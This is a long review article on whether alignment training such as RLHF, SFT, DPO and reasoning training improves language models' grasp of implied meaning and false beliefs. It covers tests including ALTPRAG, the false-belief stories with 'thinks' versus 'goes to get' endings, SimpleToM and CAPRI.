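Here u is the utterance, z the intended meaning and c the context. The base speaker S₀ gives the probability of choosing u, and the listener L scores how well u conveys z. Suppose a host wants to show that an offer of dumplings is sincere. The base speaker assigns probability 0.7 to "More?" and 0.3 to "Please, I made far too many". The listener scores them 0.2 and 0.8 for conveying sincerity. The products are 0.14 and 0.24, so the combined speaker chooses the longer offer with probability 0.24 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 63%.

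Nguyen showed that RLHF is equivalent to approximating such a speaker, with the reward model in the listener's place. This does not establish that the reward model understands anyone, because a reward model that scored replies only by length would fit the same equation. The equation also describes how a speaker chooses words, while the test questions mostly require a model to interpret them.

### Early tests of implied meaning

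The first results on tuned models were discouraging. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 on 1,954 three-choice questions about everyday situations. It got at most 55% right, more than 30 percentage points below people. In one item, Aubrey babysits Tracy's children to earn extra money, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 answered that Tracy would save up for a vacation, which is what Aubrey might do. In a footnote, Sap and colleagues add that InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made from GPT-3 using human feedback, did similarly, but they report no figures, so the evidence is thin. It fits the idea that early feedback training mainly taught models to read the user, since these questions are about people in a story.

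Results on implicature were better. Ruis and colleagues took 600 exchanges like Esther and Juan's and made two versions of each, one ending "which means yes" and the other "which means no". For most models, an item counted as correct if the model gave the right version the higher probability. People scored 86%, and chance was 50%. Without examples in the prompt, the base models scored 51% to 61%, while OpenAI's tuned GPT-3 models scored 71% to 72%.

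The kind of tuning mattered. Google tuned Flan-T5 on existing test datasets, with one instruction per dataset. It scored 61%, and the other model of this kind did worse. The models that did well had learned from data in which every example had its own instruction. BlenderBot, tuned on dialogue, scored only 53%. This fits poorly with the idea that practice in conversation is what helps, though BlenderBot was also small, with 2.7 billion parameters.

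One comparison in the study is properly matched, because Cohere, an AI company, made its 52-billion-parameter Command model by instruction-tuning the base model it is compared with. With no examples in the prompt, the base model scored 58.5% and Command 60.2%. With five examples, they scored 65.1% and 75.4%. Giving Command examples with random labels did not lower its accuracy, so the examples seem to have clarified the format rather than taught the task. Both models had seen the expected format when the ten-point gap appeared, so the gap is harder to dismiss as a failure to understand the question.

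Some implicatures hardly depend on the situation. The word "some" nearly always implies "not all", and a model could learn that as a fixed association. Others have to be worked out from context each time, as when someone turns down a nightcap by saying they have to get up early. The second kind was often harder for both models and people. Examples in the prompt narrowed the gap for Command, but GPT-4, added in a later version of the study, still did markedly better on the first kind. Ruis and colleagues acknowledged that they could not run a controlled test of tuning because the companies kept its details secret.

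### Two ways to say yes

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, had open checkpoints from successive stages of training, which earlier researchers lacked. Their test, ALTPRAG, uses an idea from pragmatics, the study of how context shapes meaning. When two wordings would convey the same fact, a speaker's choice between them often reveals something more.

In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. The colleague could reply "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?", both of which mean yes. The model has to explain the intention behind one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. According to the reference answers, the first is sincere and suits a speaker who wants to be open, while the second uses sarcasm to keep things playful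 and can strengthen rapport between people who enjoy joking.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the replies and the reference explanations, based on scenarios from two earlier datasets. Three of the researchers, all with undergraduate training in pragmatics, checked 1,298 items and kept the 650 that all three approved. Each of these has two replies, and asking about each reply separately brought the total to 1,300 items.

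The dumpling problem calls for this kind of reasoning, because how seriously to take a refusal depends on whether the guest could simply have said yes. But ALTPRAG supplies both alternatives, so a model does not have to identify which replies a given convention allows.

Yu and colleagues tested 22 models. Six lines of models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters in total, each supplied a base, an SFT and a DPO version, and the other four were small Qwen3 base models. GPT-4.1 compared each explanation with the reference and scored it from 1 to 10. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and the DPO versions generally reached 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also chose the better of two explanations from different stages of the same line. These are its choices, rounded to whole percentages:

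| Model line | SFT beat base | DPO beat SFT | DPO beat base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73 | 80 | 89 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72 | 77 | 90 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43 | 92 | 86 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 68 | 55 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | 74 | 68 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Tülu 3) | 61 | 90 | 89 |

The DPO version beat the base version in every line. SFT did not always help, since the base version of OLMo 2 32B won 57% of its comparisons with the SFT version. Yu and colleagues do not discuss this exception, and they describe the improvement from base to SFT to DPO as holding across families and sizes. SFT also helped the larger Llama model less than the smaller one. Large base models may already infer most of what a speaker intends, which would leave SFT less to add.

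The base models' scores support the idea that much of the ability comes from pretraining. Qwen3 1.7B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 6.48. OLMo 2 7B, which has four times as many parameters but was trained on only about 4 trillion tokens, averaged 6.13.

GPT-4.1 also classified why each winning explanation was better. The most common reason at every stage was that the explanation went beyond the literal words to the speaker's goal. The DPO versions won a larger share of their comparisons by addressing roles, relationships and politeness than versions at earlier stages did. In one example, a house painter carrying a heavy tray asks his brother to move a ladder, and the brother can answer "Sure thing, I'll get it out of your way right now" or "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now." The base version of OLMo 2 7B wrongly wrote that the second reply does not necessarily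 offer help. The SFT version avoided this mistake because it noted the eagerness of the first reply but did not interpret the second. The DPO version read both replies correctly and added that the first would suit someone who wanted to seem reliable and considerate.

The DPO version corrected a misreading here, as the rival view predicts. Its remark about the considerate helper may show insight into how the brother wants to appear, but a model that had learned to mention consideration in every answer would have written much the same thing. The surface view also predicts a shift towards social roles and politeness, because raters like to read about them.

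### A judge with a taste for explanations

An aligned model wrote the reference answers, and another aligned model from the same company judged the results. The judge might therefore favour fluent explanations written in an aligned model's style. As precautions, Yu and colleagues used the same prompt at every stage, one designed to draw helpful answers from base models, and told the judge, GPT-4.1, to assess content and ignore format. They also excluded incoherent answers from the average scores, so gibberish does not explain the base models' lower averages.

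Examples in the paper's appendix suggest that the problem remains. A nervous skydiver jokes that the parachute he packed won't open, and his instructor assures him that they have double-checked it. Both the SFT and DPO versions of a Llama model explained that the instructor wanted to reassure him. GPT-4.1 preferred the DPO answer, which was about 160 words long, while the SFT answer was about 95. It praised the DPO answer's mention of professionalism as a match for the reference. In another example, someone asked about Chinese food replies that they have "survived a couple of meals". GPT-4.1 preferred the base model's explanation because it recognised the humour, but that explanation never mentions humour. The judge's errors therefore don't always help aligned models.

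To address such worries, the researchers compared GPT-4.1's judgments with people's. Two trained annotators scored 50 explanations from each stage. Their scores correlated with GPT-4.1's at 0.85 for both base and SFT models and 0.65 for DPO models, where 1 would mean the same ranking. For each comparison of stages, they also chose between the explanations in 50 pairs. Agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.56 for base against SFT, 0.73 for SFT against DPO and 0.67 for base against DPO.

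The correlations are weaker evidence against the objection than they seem, because they compare explanations from the same stage. If GPT-4.1 gave every DPO explanation one extra point for polish, the ranking within that stage, and therefore the correlation, would not change. The κ figures are more relevant because they concern choices between stages, and they make it unlikely that the DPO versions win only because of a quirk of GPT-4.1. But people can also mistake a polished explanation for a perceptive one, and the same references guided the whole evaluation.

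Yu and colleagues also repeated Ruis's yes-or-no test, which requires no explanation from the model, without examples in the prompt. The base versions of OLMo 2 7B and 32B scored 71.7% and 75.5%, about as well as OpenAI's tuned GPT-3 models or better. Better pretraining had thus closed a gap that once seemed to require instruction tuning, although the newer base models may also have seen the published test, or similar text, during pretraining. Yu and colleagues reported this test only for base models. Running it on the SFT and DPO versions as well would have shown whether alignment improves the inference when the model's writing isn't graded.

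### Later studies of the training stages

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, offer another way to read the shift towards politeness. They used a task in which a speaker has to tell a friend what they thought of, say, a cake. The model knows how many stars out of five the speaker would give it and picks one of eight descriptions. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing". A formula fitted to such choices estimates how much weight the speaker gives to three goals:

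U = ω₁ × (being informative) + ω₂ × (making the listener feel good) + ω₃ × (appearing to balance the two in a certain way)

The researchers tracked these weights through eight training runs, which combined two instruction-tuned models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the data or the method, much as pretraining did in ALTPRAG.

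So preference training can quickly change how much weight a model gives to tact. After such a change, a model might write more about politeness in ALTPRAG without being any better at recognising what a speaker intends. This is only a possible explanation, because Murthy and colleagues tested what models say rather than how they interpret others, and they started from instruction-tuned models.

Other work trains models directly on implied meaning. According to Yu and colleagues, *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models* (Wu et al., 2024) showed that preference optimisation could improve models' understanding of it with little loss of general performance.

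*PragReST* (2026) comes closest to rewarding inference itself. A model first learns from worked examples that compare what a speaker said with what they could have said instead. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for arriving at the intended meaning, so a warm but mistaken interpretation should get no reward. General alignment training seldom has a known correct answer to check against, so gains from targeted training show that post-training can teach a model to interpret speakers, but not that ordinary helpfulness training does.

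## Whether the gains extend to beliefs that are not stated

False-belief stories avoid ALTPRAG's main weakness because nobody has to grade an explanation. They also directly test the view that post-training improves only the surface. No story states where Sean believes the book is after Anna moves it. Half end with "Sean thinks the book is in the …" and half with "Sean goes to get the book from the …". If the surface view is right, post-training should do little for the "goes to get" items, and any gain should appear on the "thinks" items, because "thinks" signals that the question is about a mind.

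### What tuning does to each ending

To test whether post-training acts as a cooperative pressure, Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the 192 items to 17 open models from six families. The models range from 270 million to 70 billion parameters and come in base, instruct and, in a few cases, reasoning versions. The researchers also searched the Olmo models' published training data for the stories and found none.

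They then estimated how the story, the ending and the type of training change the odds of a correct answer. The estimates are in log-odds, where adding 0.69 doubles the odds and subtracting 0.69 halves them.

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "Goes to get" instead of "thinks" | −1.11 | −1.40 to −0.84 |
| Extra effect of that change in true-belief stories | +2.07 | 1.70 to 2.46 |
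| Instruct version instead of base | +0.33 | 0.07 to 0.57 |
| Extra effect of instruct on false beliefs with "goes to get" | +0.37 | 0.02 to 0.72 |
| Reasoning version instead of base | +0.74 | 0.10 to 1.39 |
| Extra effect of reasoning on false beliefs with "goes to get" | −1.09 | −1.93 to −0.24 |
| Extra effect of reasoning in true-belief stories | −0.93 | −1.73 to −0.11 |

To express these estimates as percentages, suppose that a base model gets 80% of the false-belief items right when they end with "thinks". If the regression uses the usual coding, in which the estimates add up, the same model should get about 57% right with "goes to get". Its instruct version should get 85% with "thinks" and 73% with "goes to get", and its reasoning version 89% and 48%. The 80% is invented, and the other figures are calculated from it and the estimates.

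Instruction tuning thus helped more with the ending that has no mental word in it, the opposite of what the surface view predicts. The extra benefit of 0.37 is uncertain because its interval nearly reaches zero. But even a value of zero would mean that the gain carried over in full to the implicit items, and only a clearly negative value would support the surface view.

The estimate for the reasoning versions is clearly negative. They improved on false beliefs when the word "thinks" was present and got worse when it was absent, much as a critic of alignment would expect. The reasoning versions came only from OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, which helps explain the wide intervals.

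### The pull of "thinks"

Replacing "thinks" with "goes to get" in the ending lowers a base model's log-odds by 1.11 when Sean was away and has a false belief, but raises them by 0.96 (2.07 minus 1.11) when he watched and has a true one. Kouwenhoven and colleagues call this reversal a crossover. They also describe implicit endings as harder in general, but on this reading of the estimates, they are harder only in false-belief stories.

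A single tendency would produce both halves of the crossover. After the word "thinks", models more often name the place where Sean left the book, which is right if he didn't see it being moved and wrong if he did.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues favour an explanation from linguistics. A speaker who knew that Bo had gone to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store", so someone who says "Alex thinks" usually doesn't know whether Bo went, or knows that he didn't. Linguists call "think" a non-factive verb because it does not commit the speaker to the truth of what follows. Some argue that it also carries an anti-presupposition, a weak hint that what follows is false. A model that has learned from text how people use "thinks" would therefore associate the word with false beliefs.

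In conversation this is a sensible inference, close to the kind that ALTPRAG rewards. It misleads here because the researchers, by design, put "thinks" into half of the stories whether or not Sean was wrong.

To check that the ending drives the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues altered the internal state of OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They took pairs of items that differed only in the ending, recorded the model's state at the last word of each, and subtracted the "goes to get" state from the "thinks" state. They could then add the result, which they call a think vector, to the model's state or subtract it while the model processed another item. For each story, they built the vector from the other eleven stories so it could not carry that story's content.

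The vector worked best at layers 10 to 12. Adding it to items with "goes to get" raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones, as if the items had contained "thinks". Subtracting it from items with "thinks" had the opposite effect. But adding the vector to false-belief items that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy, perhaps because the word and the vector together disrupted the model.

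The internal difference between the two endings causes the bias, at least in this model. It is less clear whether this is because "thinks" hints at error, since the endings differ in other ways too. "Goes to get" describes a trip to a real object, which might make a model more likely to choose the object's real location. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is based on only two verbs and suggest testing others, such as "believe" and "assume".

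### Why false-belief accuracy alone misleads

The true-belief items are there to catch a model that always names the original place, and a simple score takes both kinds of item into account:

score = false-belief accuracy + true-belief accuracy − 1

The score is how often a model names the original place when Sean was away, minus how often it does so when he watched. It is 0 for any model that ignores what Sean saw and 1 for a perfect one. Kouwenhoven and colleagues do not report it, so the scores below are calculated from the accuracies they give for the OLMo 2 models at the end of pretraining. Each accuracy covers 48 items.

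| Model | Ending | False belief | True belief | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | thinks | 0.292 | 0.750 | 0.042 |
| | goes to get | 0.250 | 0.771 | 0.021 |
| OLMo 2 7B | thinks | 0.562 | 0.688 | 0.250 |
| | goes to get | 0.042 | 1.000 | 0.042 |
| OLMo 2 13B | thinks | 0.938 | 0.188 | 0.126 |
| | goes to get | 0.542 | 0.896 | 0.438 |
| OLMo 2 32B | thinks | 0.979 | 0.354 | 0.333 |
| | goes to get | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.583 |

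OLMo 2 13B scores lower with "thinks" (0.938 + 0.188 − 1 = 0.126) than with "goes to get" (0.542 + 0.896 − 1 = 0.438), although its accuracy on false beliefs alone is 94% with "thinks" and close to guessing with "goes to get". With "thinks", the model named the original place in 45 of the 48 stories where the character was away during the move, but also in 39 of the 48 where the character watched it. Most of its 94% therefore reflects a habit of naming the original place after "thinks".

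The 7B model shows the opposite problem. With "goes to get", it almost always named the object's current place, so it got every true-belief item right but scored only 0.042. Unlike the two larger models, it does better overall with "thinks" than without it.

Model size has a similarly mixed effect. Across the whole sample, larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, so a study that reported only the false-belief results would exaggerate the benefit of scale.

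### What each stage of post-training adds

The same problem affects any claim about alignment. If tuning only made a model name the original place more often, its false-belief accuracy would rise even though it tracked beliefs no better.

This possibility is realistic because something like it seems to happen during pretraining. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) followed OLMo 2 13B from early pretraining to its final instruct version. Late in the first stage of pretraining, the model's accuracy on false beliefs with "goes to get" suddenly rose, just as its accuracy on true beliefs with "thinks" suddenly fell. A general shift towards the original place would explain both changes.

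During the later stages, accuracy with "thinks" hardly changed, but accuracy on false beliefs with "goes to get" improved markedly. Rivière and colleagues consider these items the most diagnostic because neither the wording nor the object's current location indicates the right answer. They credit SFT and DPO with the improvement, although the "thinks" bias persisted through every stage.

Whether the improvement is real depends on the model's accuracy on the matching true-belief items. If tuning raised the 13B model's accuracy on false beliefs with "goes to get" from 54% to 80% while its true-belief accuracy stayed at about 90%, its score would rise from 0.44 to 0.70. The score would not change if true-belief accuracy also fell by 26 points. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that post-training had little effect on the true-belief accuracy of most OLMo 2 models, including the 13B model, so it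 seems to have become better at distinguishing the two kinds of story.

The result is worse for the largest model, OLMo 2 32B. It gained the least on false beliefs, where it had little room to improve, and lost a good deal of accuracy on true ones, so its score probably fell. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have learned the general plot of false-belief stories and apply it too readily. The 1B model also lost accuracy on true beliefs with "goes to get", but it had hardly been tracking beliefs before.

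In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran the same items on a larger sample of 41 open models and found less evidence that alignment helps. Of model size, amount of training text and whether a model had gone through instruction tuning, only size reliably predicted overall accuracy. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an increase in accuracy of about 8 percentage points. The base version of OLMo 2 13B was among the top performers, along with its tuned versions.

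This result is compatible with the gains on implicit false beliefs. Trott and colleagues averaged accuracy over both kinds of story and both endings, so an improvement on one quarter of the items would barely change the average, and a loss elsewhere could cancel it. They also fitted one regression to all 41 models instead of comparing each tuned model with its own base. Still, their result limits how much benefit anyone can claim from tuning on the test as a whole.

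The test format might have lowered the tuned models' scores, since they learn to answer questions rather than finish sentences. Trott and colleagues checked this by asking 21 tuned models "Where does David think the wine is?" and similar questions in each model's own chat format. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve.

Other experiments suggest that tuning mostly draws on inferences that base models can already make. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* distinguishes beliefs that a text states from beliefs that a model has to derive. In a typical example of a derived belief, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so the model has to infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B changed its answer about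 Carol's belief to match in 99% of cases. So a base model of this size can already derive simple unstated beliefs from what a character could see.

In the same experiments, the researchers also looked for changes inside the tuned model. In the base models, the internal component that controls answers about asserted beliefs also largely controls answers about derived ones. In the instruct version of Qwen2.5 7B, its control over answers about derived beliefs was weaker, at 47% of its full range. The researchers think tuning had enlarged the part that handles derivation. OLMo 2 7B Instruct showed no such change, so this may be specific to Qwen.

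### People make the same mistake

Trott and colleagues also compared the models with the 613 people from the original study, who were right about 83% of the time. The best of the 41 models got 74.5% right and the average one 56.4%. Only 14 models reliably distinguished the stories in which the character saw the move from those in which he didn't. On the score above, people get roughly 0.65 and the best models 0.49.

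People show the "thinks" bias too, naming the original place more often after "thinks" than after the other ending. The size of this effect was at the 49th percentile of the models' effects, so the bias is not evidence that a model lacks something people have. But what the character saw affected people's answers more than it affected any model's.

That difference explains why a similar bias does much more damage in models. The human effect of 1.02 log-odds cuts the odds of a correct true-belief answer to a little over a third. With that reduction, a person who would otherwise be right 85% of the time drops to about 67%, while a model that would otherwise be right 60% of the time drops to about 35%, well below chance.

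Children go through a phase that resembles the models' pattern more closely. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) reviews evidence that children who have just mastered false-belief stories begin to fail the true-belief versions, and recover only at about age eight to ten. One of the two main explanations is that these children don't yet understand beliefs and follow a rule of thumb that people who lose sight of a scene will get things wrong. The other is that they understand beliefs but find the question odd, because asking where someone will look suggests that the person might be mistaken.

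Schidelko and Rakoczy tested 165 children aged four to seven with a story that had two characters, one who was right and one who was wrong. This made the question less odd, and the children did well. The psychologist William Fabricius objected that the older children accounted for this result. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, replied that the relevant children are those who had already passed a false-belief test, and that among them, every age group got at least 75% right.

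The rule of thumb does not explain the larger models' results well. Sean also leaves the room in the true-belief stories, after watching the move, so a model that followed the rule should fail with either ending. But OLMo 2 13B got 90% of these items right with "goes to get" and 19% with "thinks". The oddness of the question explains these results better, since it is much the same idea as the anti-presupposition.

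But the remedy that worked for children does not seem to work for OLMo 2 13B. Rivière and colleagues changed the last sentence of each story to ask about the character who had moved the object, as in "Anna thinks the book is in the …". Anna always knows where the book is, and the false-belief stories even give a reason to ask about her, because Sean is wrong and she is right. The model still favoured the book's original place for Anna after "thinks", and did so more strongly when Sean did not know the book had been moved.

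Rivière and colleagues ran this test at the end of the first stage of pretraining, so it does not show whether post-training corrects the error. The comparison with children is also loose, since asking what Anna thinks about a book she has just moved may itself be odd. Still, the result suggests that a model can detect that somebody in a story is mistaken without keeping track of who it is. The same model correctly answered questions about where the object was at the start and the end and who had moved it, but not about who had put it in its original place.

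Experiments on a different model suggest a mechanism that might produce such errors. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2.5 14B Instruct answers false-belief questions. They found a group of attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that respond when a record no longer matches the world. The record can be a character's belief, but it can also be a photograph of a food truck taken before the truck moved, or a copy of a list in a computer program made before the list changed.

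Sahin and colleagues then took the internal signal for "outdated" from the photograph stories and added it to belief stories. This shifted the model's answers about beliefs by 23.2 units on its internal scale, slightly more than the 20.9-unit shift produced by the signal taken from the belief stories themselves. If the signal indicates that something in the story is out of date but does not reliably indicate whose belief it is, a model could easily attribute Sean's mistake to Anna. This is a conjecture, because Sahin and colleagues did not test stories in which two characters hold different beliefs or whether post-training sharpens the signal.

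### Reasoning models that get to reason

Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored the reasoning versions like the others, by the probability of the next word. Models trained to write out their reasoning therefore had to answer without doing so, and the estimate of −1.09 may be a poor guide to how they perform in normal use.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, let reasoning models think first. They compared nine models on three multiple-choice tests of theory of mind, with mixed results. Reasoning models did better on ToMBench, which covers emotions, desires and intentions as well as beliefs. They did worse in every pairing on ToMATO, which uses conversations, and the results varied on HiToM, which goes up to beliefs about beliefs about beliefs about beliefs:

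| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.694 | 0.782 | 0.763 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.549 | 0.749 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.558 | 0.705 | 0.674 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 0.481 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.586 | 0.732 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | 0.680 | 0.714 | 0.775 |

Each pair of Qwen3 rows compares one model with its thinking switched on and off, so the rows measure the effect of thinking at the time of the answer, not of reasoning training.

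Gong and colleagues argue that long deliberation hurts performance. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered in answers of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 0.838 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.693 at the highest. However, the researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens (short chunks of text) wherever they could, which is very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters in English. Some of the longest answers may therefore have failed because they were cut off before giving a result. When the researchers stopped Qwen3 8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, it scored 0.706 on HiToM, better than in either of its normal modes. That could mean that further thinking is harmful, or only that the model needed space to finish its answer.

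Other work is more favourable to reasoning training. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) proposes that reasoning training makes a model's existing answers more robust rather than giving it new ways to reason. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to theory-of-mind problems and reports that models that wrote out their reasoning learned to track the key changes in a story. It also warns that models can solve many of the standard datasets through shortcuts. Ordinary reasoning training does less to reward tracking the changes in a story.

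### How much of the surface view survives

The gains from instruction tuning extend to unstated beliefs, including in items with no mental-state word, so the claim that alignment improves only the surface is too strong for these models. The true-belief controls still give that claim some support, because accuracy on them mostly did not change and clearly fell in OLMo 2 32B. A model that had become generally better at tracking beliefs should have improved on the controls too, unless it was already close to perfect, and the larger OLMo 2 models were far from perfect with "thinks".

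None of these stories varies culture, so they don't test the part of the surface view that concerns it. A cultural version could leave out the move and have a visitor look for eggs in an unfamiliar kitchen. A visitor used to buying eggs from an unrefrigerated shelf may try the counter, while one used to buying them cold may open the fridge. Each visitor would serve as the control for the other, and a model that always answered "fridge" would score 0.

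## Whether models act on what they infer about people

A model may work out that a visitor expects to find the eggs on the counter, yet write the visitor a breakfast note that doesn't say they are in the fridge. That would be a failure of applied inference, which false-belief stories barely test. Aligned models show a large gap between making an inference and using it on tests that measure the two separately. It is harder to say whether alignment causes the gap, because most of these tests did not include base models.

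### Mouldy chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, ask three questions about each of 1,147 two-sentence stories. They later presented the test, with newer models added, at the ICLR conference in 2026. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
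- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Anyone who knows that the can is opaque will answer "no", "pay" and "yes". The story avoids words such as "sees" and "thinks", and only the question about awareness names a mental state. Language models wrote the stories, and Gu and colleagues kept those that three annotators approved in every respect. They tested 21 aligned models, including these (percentages correct):

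| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1 | 32.9 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
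| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Llama 3.1 405B correctly identified in nearly every story that the character was unaware, but got 90% of the judgments wrong. Each question has two options. Guessing would have scored 50%, so something must have biased the model towards the wrong answer. People were fairly consistent across the three questions in a sample of 50 stories. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, so the scores may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

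The awareness scores may overstate the models' ability, however. Every main character in SimpleToM is unaware of something, so the correct answer to the first question is always "no". Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on it, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62.1%. The smaller model is unlikely to understand people better, and may just tend to say "no". Gu and colleagues defend the design by arguing that when someone's belief is true, a correct answer does not reveal whether the model used the belief or the facts. That is right for a single story, but adding a matched story about a transparent tub would reveal whether a model always says "no", much as the true-belief versions of Sean's story do.

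### What a reminder can fix

In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control instead of offering to help. When told to think step by step, it gave the same answer. Its reasoning cited safety as the neighbour's main concern but did not address how the neighbour could know about the snake.

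Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness helped more than a general instruction to reason. The last column combines the reminder with an instruction to think about what each person is aware of:

| Model | Question | No help | Step by step | Reminder | Reminder and awareness instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | behaviour | 58.2 | 57.2 | 89.5 | 94.9 |
| | judgment | 10.0 | 35.2 | 25.8 | 90.7 |
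| GPT-4o | behaviour | 49.5 | 62.8 | 82.8 | 93.5 |
| | judgment | 15.3 | 39.2 | 42.2 | 94.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | behaviour | 67.0 | 77.2 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| | judgment | 24.9 | 39.4 | 84.1 | 96.5 |

The models could therefore infer from "Mary doesn't know" that "Mary will pay", but often didn't do so unprompted. Gu and colleagues see the need for such specific help as a sign of fragility. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test of strategic choices. Most models chose much better when the prompt listed what each player knew, although they could have worked this out themselves. The weakest models did not benefit.

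Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether models lack the ability to apply what they recognise or have it but fail to use it. On SimpleToM, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Adding brief training on an answered question from the same family of scenarios raised it only to 69.7%, so most of the improvement needed no new learning.

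These numbers depend heavily on the method. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model. On judgment, they had measured 54.6%, while Saxena and colleagues got 26.2%. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers, which may explain the difference. Giving Llama examples with answers raised its score on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its score on judgment to 14.0%.

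Some failures remained even after the models had the relevant facts. DynToM, another of their tests, has questions about how people's mental states change over time, each with seven or eight options. Given a table of the correct mental states, Llama still answered only 22.0% correctly, and Qwen2.5 7B 42.2%. Saxena and colleagues conclude that models can recover some applied ability with help, but whether they lack the rest remains open.

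### The right country and the wrong unit

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) introduces CAPRI, a test that depends on culture, unlike any of SimpleToM's stories. It has 4,992 English conversations between a user and a chatbot, each about a picture. The users come from ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. In most versions, the user never names the country but provides at most two cues, such as a personal name or phone number format.

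In one of Miao and colleagues' test conversations, the user gives his name as Antoine, provides a French mobile number and asks for the temperature on a thermometer that shows both Fahrenheit and Celsius. In the American version, his name is James and his number starts with (302). A chatbot that adapts to its user should answer Antoine in Celsius and James in Fahrenheit. Other conversations concern distances, speeds, room sizes and prices. The researchers scored only the unit, so misreading the thermometer did not count as an error.

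They also asked the models separately where the user was from. A formula links the two tasks:

P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) × P(B | X)

Here X is the conversation, B is a possible country and y is an answer. The formula leaves out the picture. P(B | X) is the probability the model assigns to the user coming from B, and P(y | X, B) is the probability that it would give answer y to a user from B. The sum weights each country's answer by the chance that the user comes from there.

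Suppose a model assigns probability 0.8 to Antoine being French and 0.2 to his being American. If it would use Celsius with probability 0.95 for a French user and 0.05 for an American, it should use Celsius for Antoine with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. A further cue that made it certain he was French would raise this to 0.95. But if it uses Celsius half the time regardless of the user's country, the probability stays at 0.5 whatever it infers about Antoine. These numbers are invented, but the models behaved more like the second case.

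The models named the right country about 80% of the time with a single cue and almost always with two. Without any cue, they chose the right unit roughly 30% to 60% of the time, more often than they named the right country, because a model can guess a plausible unit from the picture. But their choice of unit improved much more slowly as cues accumulated, even though the prompt told them to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. When the user said "I am from France", the gap narrowed for every model except Llama 3.2 11B Vision, so the others had evidently learned most of the conventions.

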